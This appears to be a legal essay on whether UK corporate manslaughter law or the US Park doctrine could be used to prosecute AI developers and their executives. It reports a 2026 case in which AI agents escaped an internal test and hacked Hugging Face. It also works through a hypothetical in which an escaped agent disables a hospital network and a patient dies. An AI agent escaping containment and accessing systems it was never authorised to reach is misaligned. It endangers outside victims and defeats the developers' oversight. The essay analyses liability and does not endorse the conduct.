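# Corporate manslaughter and the responsible corporate officer doctrine as models for prosecuting AI executives

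## Why ordinary criminal law has trouble reaching AI executives

Corporate manslaughter and the responsible corporate officer doctrine are parts of criminal law that deal with serious harm by businesses. Corporate manslaughter is a UK offence, dating from the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, that only an organisation can commit. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is American, and lawyers usually call it the Park doctrine, after the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*. It lets a court convict a senior officer of certain regulatory violations that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct, even if the officer didn't take part in them or know of them. Both come up as models for prosecuting AI developers (the companies that train and operate the most capable AI models) and the people who run them.

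Special models for prosecuting AI executives attract interest because a prosecutor must normally identify a person who did something wrong and prove what that person was thinking. When an AI system causes harm, there may be no such person, or a dozen people may each have made a small mistake.

### Levels of fault

Most serious crimes have two elements, a guilty act and a guilty mind. The act can be an omission if the defendant had a duty to act. The guilty mind is the mental state that the offence requires, and the law ranks these states by how blameworthy they are.

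A driver who never checks the tyres, and skids on bald ones into a cyclist, is negligent for missing a risk that a careful person would have seen. Ordinary negligence is enough for a civil compensation claim and for some minor offences. For manslaughter, English courts require gross negligence, which means conduct far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

Recklessness, the next level of fault above negligence, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If a mechanic has warned the driver that the brakes are failing, and the driver takes the car out anyway to avoid being late, the driver is reckless. A negligent driver may cause an identical crash without being aware of the risk, so the outcome of a trial often depends on what the defendant had heard or read beforehand.

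Intention is the highest level of fault, as when the driver steers at a pedestrian in order to hurt him. Many US offences require only knowledge, which is slightly less. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, defines knowledge as awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal. Deliberately avoiding those facts can also count as knowledge, so a driver who tells the mechanic not to share the test results may still be treated as knowing what they show.

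Strict liability offences do not require the prosecutor to prove a guilty mind. A driver doing 40 in a 30 zone is guilty of speeding even if a broken speedometer showed 29. Such offences are easy to prove, but Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory and "public welfare" offences with modest penalties, and presumes a fault requirement where the penalty and the stigma are severe. A prosecutor who wants a long prison sentence will therefore probably have to prove fault.

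### Convicting a company

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be charged with a crime, so prosecutors have to pursue the company that ran it or people inside that company. A company is a legal person, but it has no mind of its own. Courts in the United States and England both solved this problem by attributing a human being's guilt to the company, but they differ over whose guilt counts.

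Under the US rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit as part of their work and for its benefit. If a salesman bribes an official to win a contract for his employer, the employer is guilty of bribery too, even if the salesman is a junior employee.

England's older rule, the identification doctrine, is much narrower. Under it, a company is guilty only if one person senior enough to be its "directing mind" is guilty. Prosecutors ran into this limit after the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. They charged the operator, P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter. As Roper (2022) explains in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, they had to prove that a specific senior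 individual, in practice usually a director, was personally guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. They failed, although the case confirmed that a company could in principle face the charge. English courts also refused to let prosecutors combine the failings of several people to establish a company's guilt.

The doctrine favoured large companies. A director of a ten-person firm may well have been present at a fatal accident, but the directors of a large company are very unlikely to have had a direct hand in any death. Prosecutors indicted 30 companies for manslaughter under the old law and won convictions against eight, all of them small, according to Roper. The Home Office accepted that the doctrine made it almost impossible to convict a large company. That record led Parliament to pass the 2007 Act. Slabe reports that England has also recently widened its general rule, so that a company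 can be guilty through a senior manager acting within the scope of his or her authority.

None of this helps much when the immediate cause of the harm is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own. An agent is not an employee, let alone a senior manager, and both countries' rules still require a human with a guilty mind. There may not be one. Suppose that one engineer set up a test, another approved the schedule, a third should have been watching the logs, and each was a little careless. Even under the American rule, which is generous to prosecutors, there may be no employee's crime for the company to answer for. The технology's unpredictability makes prosecution harder still. Just Security concedes that it arguably shields developers from offences that require knowledge or wilfulness, since they can truthfully say they did not foresee the harm.

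To address this problem, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts treat an AI system's conduct as a firm's own when the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does. Slabe calls the proposal elegant but raises two objections that seem right. It ignores how good the firm's precautions were. It also attributes only the act to the firm, so a court would still have to find a state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of injurious conduct, but there would be no pattern to rely on after a first accident.

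### Two events of 2026

*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that in July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but no person had directed the intrusion.

Slabe writes that a person who did the same thing would have committed a series of offences, but no offence squarely fitted this case. Some practising lawyers see more room for a prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers recklessly causing damage. They suggest a prosecutor could argue that a company shows reckless disregard of a known risk when it tests a highly capable model with the safeguards deliberately off and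 some connection to outside networks. They acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

The wording of the provision is a problem for their theory. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 *Morris* decision, in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across a network without further direction. But Morris released that program on purpose. UK law has the same gap. Recklessness under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 concerns the harm that a deliberate act against a computer may do. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says this would not seem to cover an operator who was unaware that any such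 act would take place.

So far, officials have mostly demanded information. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer-protection laws, and Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena in the autumn (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

Florida has gone further, over a different kind of harm. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Investigators say the accused man, a student there, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about his planned attack and received answers. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person," he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the theory of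 guilt on a Florida rule that a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime may count as a principal, as responsible as the person who carried it out.

ChatGPT is not a person, though, so the theory requires a person at OpenAI who helped the gunman, and American law generally requires an aider and abettor to have acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Two earlier prosecutions show how demanding that requirement is. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached the advertisers on getting past moderation, and prosecutors won convictions of its officers under a statute with a similar intent requirement. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security attributed much of the difference to Backpage having tailored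 its service to the crime, while FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer.

OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offers the same chatbot to everybody, and its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). Legal experts interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought negligence or recklessness was the more plausible charge, though often only a misdemeanour. One of them, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, said a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and perhaps did not take it seriously enough. Florida's subpoena covers material of that sort: policies and training materials on users' threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, plus charts of OpenAI's executives and senior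 managers on three dates. These records could help show who knew of a risk and who could have acted on it, but they are less likely to show that anyone wanted the shooting to happen.

In late April 2026 Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killings of two University of South Florida students (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). On 1 June he also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in September he used that suit to try to stop OpenAI's development work (WFSU News, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September, with no charges reported. That day Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in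 Florida*), which may be a sign that he doubts how far existing law reaches.

### The hospital case

Neither event is an ideal test of executive responsibility. Nobody has reported a death from the Hugging Face intrusion, and in Florida a person is accused of the killings. A hypothetical case is a clearer test.

An AI developer is testing an agent internally when the agent reaches the internet and disables a hospital's computer network, and a patient dies as a result. Nobody told the agent to access any hospital's systems. Two months earlier, the chief executive had received a written warning that the test environment might not contain the agent. The warning came with a proposed fix, but the chief executive let the testing continue without it.

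Prosecutors could not show intention, and almost certainly could not show knowledge, because the chief executive did not know that the agent would attack anyone. Negligence is easy to argue. The main dispute would be over recklessness, and the American precedents in Just Security support different conclusions. In the Pinto case, Indiana prosecutors alleged that Ford's executives knew of a dangerous fuel-tank design and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide in three deaths. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the distracted backup driver instead. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which the dogs had threatened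 people or other animals or had been out of control. The state's Supreme Court later held that the crime requires the defendant to be aware of endangering another person's life.

The chief executive in the hospital case had one warning, about containment, so a defence lawyer would argue that knowing an agent might get out is not the same as knowing that somebody might die. That argument is weaker than it was before July 2026, because every AI developer has now heard of agents that left a test and did damage elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, because they can use a documented risk analysis to answer a charge of recklessness, but the same record would prove that the chief executive had seen the risk.

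A prosecutor would also have to decide whom to charge. A court can fine a company, put it on probation and order it to build a supervised compliance programme, but cannot imprison it, and much of the cost of a fine falls on shareholders who had no say in what the company did. An individual can go to prison, but the prosecutor normally has to prove what that person did and knew. US prosecutors charged both a company and its executives over dehumidifiers that caught fire. Gree USA, which sold them, pleaded guilty to failing to notify the product-safety regulator and was fined $500,000 as part of a $91 million settlement that also covered related companies. Two executives were tried separately and sentenced to 38 and 40 months. According to the Justice Department, as cited in Rinkerman, they knew about the fires and their duty to report them, but did not do so for at least six months while sales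 continued.

Corporate manslaughter applies to the company, while the Park doctrine applies to the officer personally. A corporate manslaughter conviction in the hospital case would therefore not give the chief executive a criminal record.

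## How a corporate manslaughter case against an AI developer would be built

Under section 18 of the UK's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an individual "cannot be guilty of aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring" corporate manslaughter. No court can therefore convict a chief executive as an accomplice to the company's offence, even if the chief executive's own decision led to the death. According to the Open University's *Corporate Killing With Impunity*, widespread business opposition to the law faded only after the government added this exemption. In *Deadly oversight* (2024), the safety activist Mick Holder wrote that campaigners had wanted negligent bosses jailed, and that the minister then responsible later called leaving directors out his biggest regret.

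The Act does allow a court to convict the company without first finding a guilty person inside it. An organisation commits the offence if "the way in which its activities are managed or organised" causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. Senior management's part must also be a substantial element in that breach. In the hospital case, the court would examine how the company ran its test, and would not have to decide whose act the agent's intrusion was or what anyone intended.

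### The company, the victim and the death

The Act covers any corporation "wherever incorporated" if the fatal harm happens in the UK or in a few other places, such as a British-registered ship. An American developer that ran its test in California could therefore be guilty if the harm happened in a Leeds hospital, but the Act would not cover harm in a Lyon hospital even if the developer was British. AI companies often operate through several legal entities, so the prosecutor would have to charge the one whose management of the test was at fault. If that entity was an American parent with few assets in Britain, collecting a fine might be difficult. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent before a case can begin in England and Wales.

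Next, the developer must have owed the patient a duty of care. The Act lists the kinds of duty that count, and the duty must also exist under the law of negligence. If a product harmed a customer, the prosecutor could use the supplier's duty, but the patient in the hospital case had no dealings with the developer. Two other kinds of duty could fit: those connected with any other "activity on a commercial basis", and those connected with using or keeping "any plant, vehicle or other thing". Testing a product before release looks like a commercial activity, and the servers are clearly things, whether or not the agent is one.

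Negligence law must still recognise a duty to the victim, and no English court has decided whether a developer owes one to a stranger harmed by an escaped agent. The closest authority is probably *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which boys from a youth detention centre escaped their supervisors on an island and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because damage to nearby boats was a foreseeable result of letting the boys escape. A prosecutor would say that the case for a duty is stronger against an AI developer, since it built the agent that escaped. The defence would answer that the boys could reach only a few boats, whereas an agent on the internet can reach computers almost anywhere, and that judges are wary of duties owed to the whole world.

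The judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, and a ruling for the defence would end the case. The prosecutor should probably win this point, because English law readily imposes a duty on those whose own activity creates a foreseeable danger of physical injury. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer could hardly call an attack on an outside network unforeseeable.

The company's management must also have caused the death, although it need not be the only cause. The defence might argue that the agent's own choice of target broke the chain of causation. English courts treat another person's free and informed act in that way, but an AI system is not a person in law. The medical evidence could be a bigger problem for the prosecutor. The patient was presumably ill already, and the hospital may have had poor backup arrangements, so the prosecutor would need doctors to testify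 that the loss of the network made the difference. In November 2025, for example, a court sentenced an NHS trust for a health and safety offence connected with a patient's death on one of its wards. The trust's barristers persuaded the court that the offence was not a significant cause of the death, as their chambers reported in Crown Office Chambers' *NHS Trust sentenced for health and safety offence on a non-causative basis* (2025).

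### How bad the breach must be

A breach is gross if the company's conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of it in the circumstances. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, how seriously, and how great a risk of death this created. It may also consider attitudes and accepted practices in the company that encouraged such failures.

The closest precedent is the case of Deco-Pak, a garden-supplies company where a robotic packing arm crushed a worker, Andrew Tibbott, in April 2017 while he was trying to clean a sensor. Becky Spencer's *The impact of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* recounts that the production line's safety fencing and automatic cut-off had been out of action since soon after the line was installed in early 2015. The machine's suppliers had warned senior management about this many times. The jury convicted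 the company, and the court fined it £700,000. Deco-Pak was at fault for running a machine without its safeguards, and a prosecutor would describe the hospital case in much the same terms.

The defence would stress the differences from the Deco-Pak case. Deco-Pak ran its line unguarded for about two years, and anyone can see that a robot arm might crush a person. The AI developer had one warning, two months old, which was about containment and did not mention a risk to life. There is also no long-settled standard for containing an AI agent, as there is for guarding machinery. Under the Act, "guidance" means documents from a body that enforces health and safety law, but jurors may consider anything else they find relevant, including the developer's own safety policies.

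The prosecutor's best evidence would be that the warning included a simple fix. The case against UK Athletics involved an equally simple precaution. The governing body pleaded guilty after a metal discus cage collapsed in high wind in 2017 and killed the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei. The cage's stabilising base plates had been missing or unused for about five years. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *UK Athletics fined £350,000 for corporate manslaughter following death of Paralympian*, following the instructions could have prevented the danger.

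However, a known danger and an easy precaution do not guarantee a manslaughter conviction. *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) concerned a 22-year-old detained patient who took her own life in 2015, after months of recorded attempts at self-harm. The sentencing judge found that staff could have locked a communal room on the ward with little more than inconvenience. Prosecutors charged the trust with corporate manslaughter and the ward manager with gross negligence manslaughter. After a trial of seven and a half months, the jury acquitted both of manslaughter and convicted both of health and safety offences. Juries do not give reasons, so the acquittals may have been based on some other element of the manslaughter charges.

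Gross breach is probably the hardest element of the hospital case to prove. The law on duty of care is less settled, but to find a gross breach, a jury would have to accept that a two-month delay in responding to a technical warning fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a company doing work that very few others do.

### The senior management test

Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities are run, or in actually running them. This is broader than the single "directing mind" that the old identification doctrine required. Roper explains that a prosecutor can add together the failings of several senior managers, even if none was grossly negligent individually. In the Deco-Pak trial, for example, the jury convicted the company but acquitted one man and could not agree on the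 managing director, Michael Hall, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. A jury later convicted Hall too.

Critics feared that the test would still favour large companies. A parliamentary committee gave the example of a fatal management failure at a factory. If the factory is the company's only one, its managers run the whole business, but if it is one of ten, a court may decide that they do not run a substantial part of the business.

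The hospital case avoids this problem because the warning went to the chief executive, who let the testing continue. If it had stopped with the head of a twelve-person testing team, the prosecutor would have to argue either that the team's work was a substantial part of the developer's activities, or that the people at the top had organised the company so badly that serious warnings did not reach them. The second argument seems better. It would also discourage executives from arranging not to be told, because a reporting system that keeps bad news from them is a way of organising the company's activities.

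### What a conviction would cost

The main penalty is a fine with no upper limit. The sentencing guidelines suggest £3 million to £20 million for a large organisation, defined as one with turnover above £50 million. The leading AI developers are far above that threshold, and a £20 million fine would be only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion. A judge may go above the range for a "very large" organisation, as Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) points out, but actual fines have been much smaller. The average in cases sentenced under the 2016 guidelines was just under £400,000 when Roper wrote. The food-waste company Greenfeeds received one of the largest fines, £2 million in 2022, after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed.

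A remedial order might matter more to an AI developer. If the prosecutor applies for one, the court can order a convicted organisation to correct the breach and any related safety deficiency in its policies, systems or practices. That wording seems broad enough for a court to require better containment before testing resumes. But no court had made such an order by 2021, because regulators normally deal with the danger long before a trial. The prosecutor must also consult a health and safety enforcement authority before applying, and these authorities have much more experience with physical workplace hazards than with AI agents.

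Courts can also make a publicity order, which requires the organisation to publicise its conviction, the details of the offence and the fine. Courts have ordered small companies to put notices in local newspapers and trade magazines. An AI developer's manslaughter conviction would be publicised even without an order.

### Charging the executive as well

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, confirms in *About corporate manslaughter* that the 2007 Act does not affect directors' personal liability under other laws. The most serious charge available against a director is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Act abolished that offence for companies, but individuals can still commit it.

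The prosecutor would have to prove that the chief executive personally owed the patient a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused the death and was bad enough to be criminal. A reasonable person in the chief executive's position must also have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017) the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that killed him. The court held that the risk had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. An AI executive who never asked what an escaped agent might do could use the same reasoning. In the hospital case the executive knew that the agent might escape, which may or may not be enough to make a serious and obvious risk of death foreseeable.

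Judges have passed long sentences for this offence. Gillian Leivers, who ran the Greenfeeds site day to day, got thirteen years. Brian Timmins, who used a digger to lift a worker onto a running industrial shredder, got seven and a half. But both were close to the work in small businesses. The head of a large AI developer would usually be several layers of management away from the test, so a company's size protects its executives under this offence much as it protected the company itself under the old law.

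Health and safety law is an easier route to a conviction. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people who do not work for them from risks created by the business, so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty is general, with no exception for software. If the company breaches it, section 37 makes a director guilty too if the offence happened with their "consent or connivance" or through their "neglect". The prosecutor does not have to prove that the breach killed anyone. The company must show that it could not reasonably have done more, which would be difficult with a written proposal for a fix in evidence. About 92% of HSE prosecutions succeed, according to Roper's figures.

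Ignoring the warning looks like neglect, so section 37 is probably the charge most likely to succeed against the chief executive. The punishment would be modest. The maximum is two years in prison, and a director of FDS Waste Services, which was convicted of corporate manslaughter over a worker's death, received a six-month suspended sentence. The underlying health and safety duties also generally concern work in Great Britain, so they might not cover a test conducted from California.

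Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 can make a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within his or her actual or apparent authority. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that reasonable precautions are no defence and that the crime need not have been for the company's benefit. Kingsley Napley concludes that a company can now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter through a senior manager. That may be right, but section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished that offence for corporations, and a court would have to decide whether the general words of the new Act override section 20.

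Even if they do, the new rule would help only where one senior manager is personally guilty. Unlike the 2007 Act, it does not let a prosecutor combine several people's smaller failings. While the rule was still a bill, the lawyer Tom McNeill objected in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* that it would punish organisations for somebody else's wrongdoing without proof that they were at fault themselves. That complaint is fair for an AI developer with careful procedures and one reckless executive. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the rule also exempts an organisation if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have committed the offence by acting that way itself. Prosecutors may be slow to use the rule, since by May 2026 they had brought no proceedings under a narrower version for economic crimes, in force since December 2023.

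### The record since 2008

Prosecutors have won many more convictions under the 2007 Act than under the old law, which produced only eight. Up to April 2021, Roper counted 42 prosecutions and 29 convictions. Of the convicted companies, 86% were micro or small businesses, with turnover of £10 million or less, and 20 of the 29 pleaded guilty. Holder obtained official figures for England and Wales showing 43 completed cases and 32 guilty verdicts by June 2024, and Steve Tombs (2026), a critic of the law's enforcement, put total convictions at 37 by June 2026. Over the same period, employers and others reported some 6,000 work-related deaths to the HSE.

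Prosecutors have won far less often against large organisations than against smaller ones. Roper found one conviction of a large company, CAV Aerospace, which had turnover of £73 million, and thirteen failed prosecutions, five of them against large or very large organisations. Prosecutors therefore won one of six cases against large defendants and 28 of 36 against others. Tombs does not count even the CAV conviction, and writes that prosecutors have yet to use the law against a large organisation.

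Roper thinks enforcement is the main obstacle to corporate manslaughter convictions, though many academics blame the senior management test. Police officers rarely investigate these deaths and seldom know health and safety law. Prosecutors are usually more likely to get a conviction on a health and safety charge, and in several cases against large companies they accepted a guilty plea to one and left the manslaughter charge on file. Large defendants can also pay for a strong defence. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust spent nearly £500,000 defending itself before a judge threw out the charge. Roper's comparison within the UK is good evidence for her view. The offence is worded the same way in Northern Ireland and Scotland, but Northern Ireland had five convictions while Scotland had brought no prosecutions.

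Her argument does not entirely clear the test of blame, as she partly concedes. She accepts that the test could reproduce the old unfairness between large and small companies, and that liability for management failure in general would have been better. Courts have hardly had to interpret the test, because so many defendants have pleaded guilty and so few have been large. A case against an AI developer would face both problems, since the defendant would be very large and have excellent lawyers, and the police would be investigating a technology that few of them understand.

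The Grenfell Tower fire in west London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, will be a much bigger test. On 30 September 2026 the police said they had given prosecutors their full case files and asked them to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 20 companies and 54 individuals, as Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reported. Prosecutors have promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. Tombs expects no trial before 2028 and thinks the trials could run into the mid-2030s.

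Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be difficult because there are many potential defendants and the chains of responsibility are complicated. Manufacturers, contractors, architects, a fire engineer and the local authority all had some part in the refurbishment that put flammable cladding on the tower. Under the 2007 Act, a prosecutor can combine the failings of senior managers within one organisation but not those of different organisations, so each organisation charged must have committed a gross breach of its own duty. An AI disaster could easily involve several organisations too, with one company training the model, another building an agent on it and a third connecting that agent to a hospital.

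## How a US prosecutor could charge an executive who failed to prevent a violation

Under the Park doctrine, an American court can convict an executive over an offence the company committed, which section 18 of the UK's 2007 Act forbids. The doctrine grew out of the prosecution of Buffalo Pharmacal, a small business that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he had known about the shipments.

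In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to restore Dotterweich's conviction, which an appeal court had overturned. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 had to cover everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal transaction, even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing. Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who at least had the opportunity to find out, rather than on consumers, who could not test drugs for themselves. Frankfurter refused to define who had a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had never clearly said the Act covered company officers.

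### The rats in Acme's warehouse

The next defendant, John Park, ran a much larger business. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses, and worked at its headquarters in Philadelphia. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent twelve days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings in the meat room and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He spoke to the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice president for Baltimore was already dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated.

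Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. He conceded under cross-examination that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the system was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill. Under the 1938 Act, food is adulterated if a company holds it in insanitary conditions where it "may have become contaminated with filth", so the offence was complete while the food was still in the warehouse. A corporate manslaughter charge, by contrast, requires a death and proof of what caused it.

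Chief Justice Warren Burger set out the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). The prosecution must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. Being president is not enough by itself. The law requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but nothing "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. The officer must then produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had that power. Burger was unsympathetic to the idea that Acme was too big for Park to control, writing that even if no president could supervise 874 stores from day to day, it did not follow that Park could not deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

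Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that an officer could be guilty without being aware of any wrongdoing, but thought a jury should have to find at least negligence. The trial judge had asked the jurors whether Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation without explaining what that meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

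### The missing offence

In the hospital case, the prosecution would fail at the first step, because the prosecutor could not find a violation by the developer. The doctrine only extends responsibility for a crime that a statute has already created, usually a strict liability offence. Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, finds it in only three federal regimes outside antitrust law: food and drugs, clean water and clean air. An escaped AI agent does not violate any of them. The federal computer crime statute covers break-ins, but its hacking offences require that somebody intended the access.

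The main state AI safety laws do not create an offence that a prosecutor could attribute to a chief executive either, because their penalties are civil. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes a death. The developer in the hospital case would have to report the death, and if its framework had promised better containment, it might also have broken the law by running the test as it did. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

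Congress has made one AI-related harm a crime, in the Take It Down Act of 2025, but that law punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Congress has not passed a general safety statute for advanced AI. Giorgos Tsetis, an entrepreneur who invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, wrote in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that Congress was still weighing safety requirements in October. A few weeks earlier, the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord at the White House, promising risk controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not an offence.

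The doctrine can already apply to AI in products that the FDA regulates. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and a company that sells such a device without the required clearance commits an offence under the 1938 Act. The head of a company selling an uncleared AI tool for reading scans could therefore face a Park prosecution, even if every reading was correct. If a food company let an AI system run its pest control and the system missed a rat infestation, the company's president would be in Park's position. The system's developer probably would not be, because it did not hold the food. Neither route applies to the hospital case, where the agent was a general-purpose system that nobody had offered as a medical product.

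### Authority, failure and powerlessness

But if Congress had made it a strict liability misdemeanour for a company to let an AI agent escape from a test, the rest of the case against the chief executive would be fairly easy. The chief executive received the warning, had the authority to stop the test or order the fix, and did neither for two months. The prosecutor would not need to prove that the chief executive foresaw a death, or even that the intrusion caused the patient's death.

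The warning would also make it difficult for the executive to blame subordinates. Park's lawyers objected when prosecutors showed the jury the 1970 letter, since it concerned a different warehouse. The Supreme Court allowed the letter because it showed that Park already had reason to doubt the people he was relying on. By the same logic, a warning about one test environment could undermine an executive's defence if an AI system escaped from another.

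The defence might call engineers to testify that nobody knows how to contain such an agent reliably, and that the proposed fix would have failed. That testimony would be a good answer to a charge of choosing the wrong fix, but weak evidence that the chief executive was powerless to prevent the violation, because the chief executive could have cancelled the test. A head of safety who had asked for the test to stop but had no authority to stop it would have a much better defence.

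Once a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, nobody can recall them, and an executive could say so in defense. But the test covers preventing a violation as well as correcting one, so a prosecutor would ask who approved the release.

### Prosecutions and sentences

The best-known modern case involved Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned the company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had been finding salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. That summer officials traced a national outbreak to its farms. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked 1,939 illnesses to the outbreak and estimated that 56,000 people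 might have fallen ill, as Stempel (2016) reported for Reuters.

The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector and selling mislabelled and contaminated eggs, and paid $6.79 million. The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, but the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

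The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, and that a three-month sentence was short enough to be constitutional without a guilty mind. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the men had been negligent, and he thought *Park* required negligence. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, called their conduct almost wholly blameless and would have ruled out prison. Two of the three judges therefore had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer who was not personally at fault. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2017, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Egg executives exhaust appeals over prison sentences* (2017).

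Whether a prosecutor must prove negligence is still open to argument. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), which its staff work from, says that a prosecutor need not prove even negligence, and Buell reads *Park* the same way. The question would hardly matter in the hospital case, where the written warning is good evidence of negligence, but it would be very important to a chief executive whom nobody had warned.

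A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a second is a felony carrying up to three years. *Jail Time for Not Knowing* (Crain, 2016) cites Thomas Higgins, a medical-device executive who was sentenced to nine months in 2011, but there was evidence that he knew of the violations.

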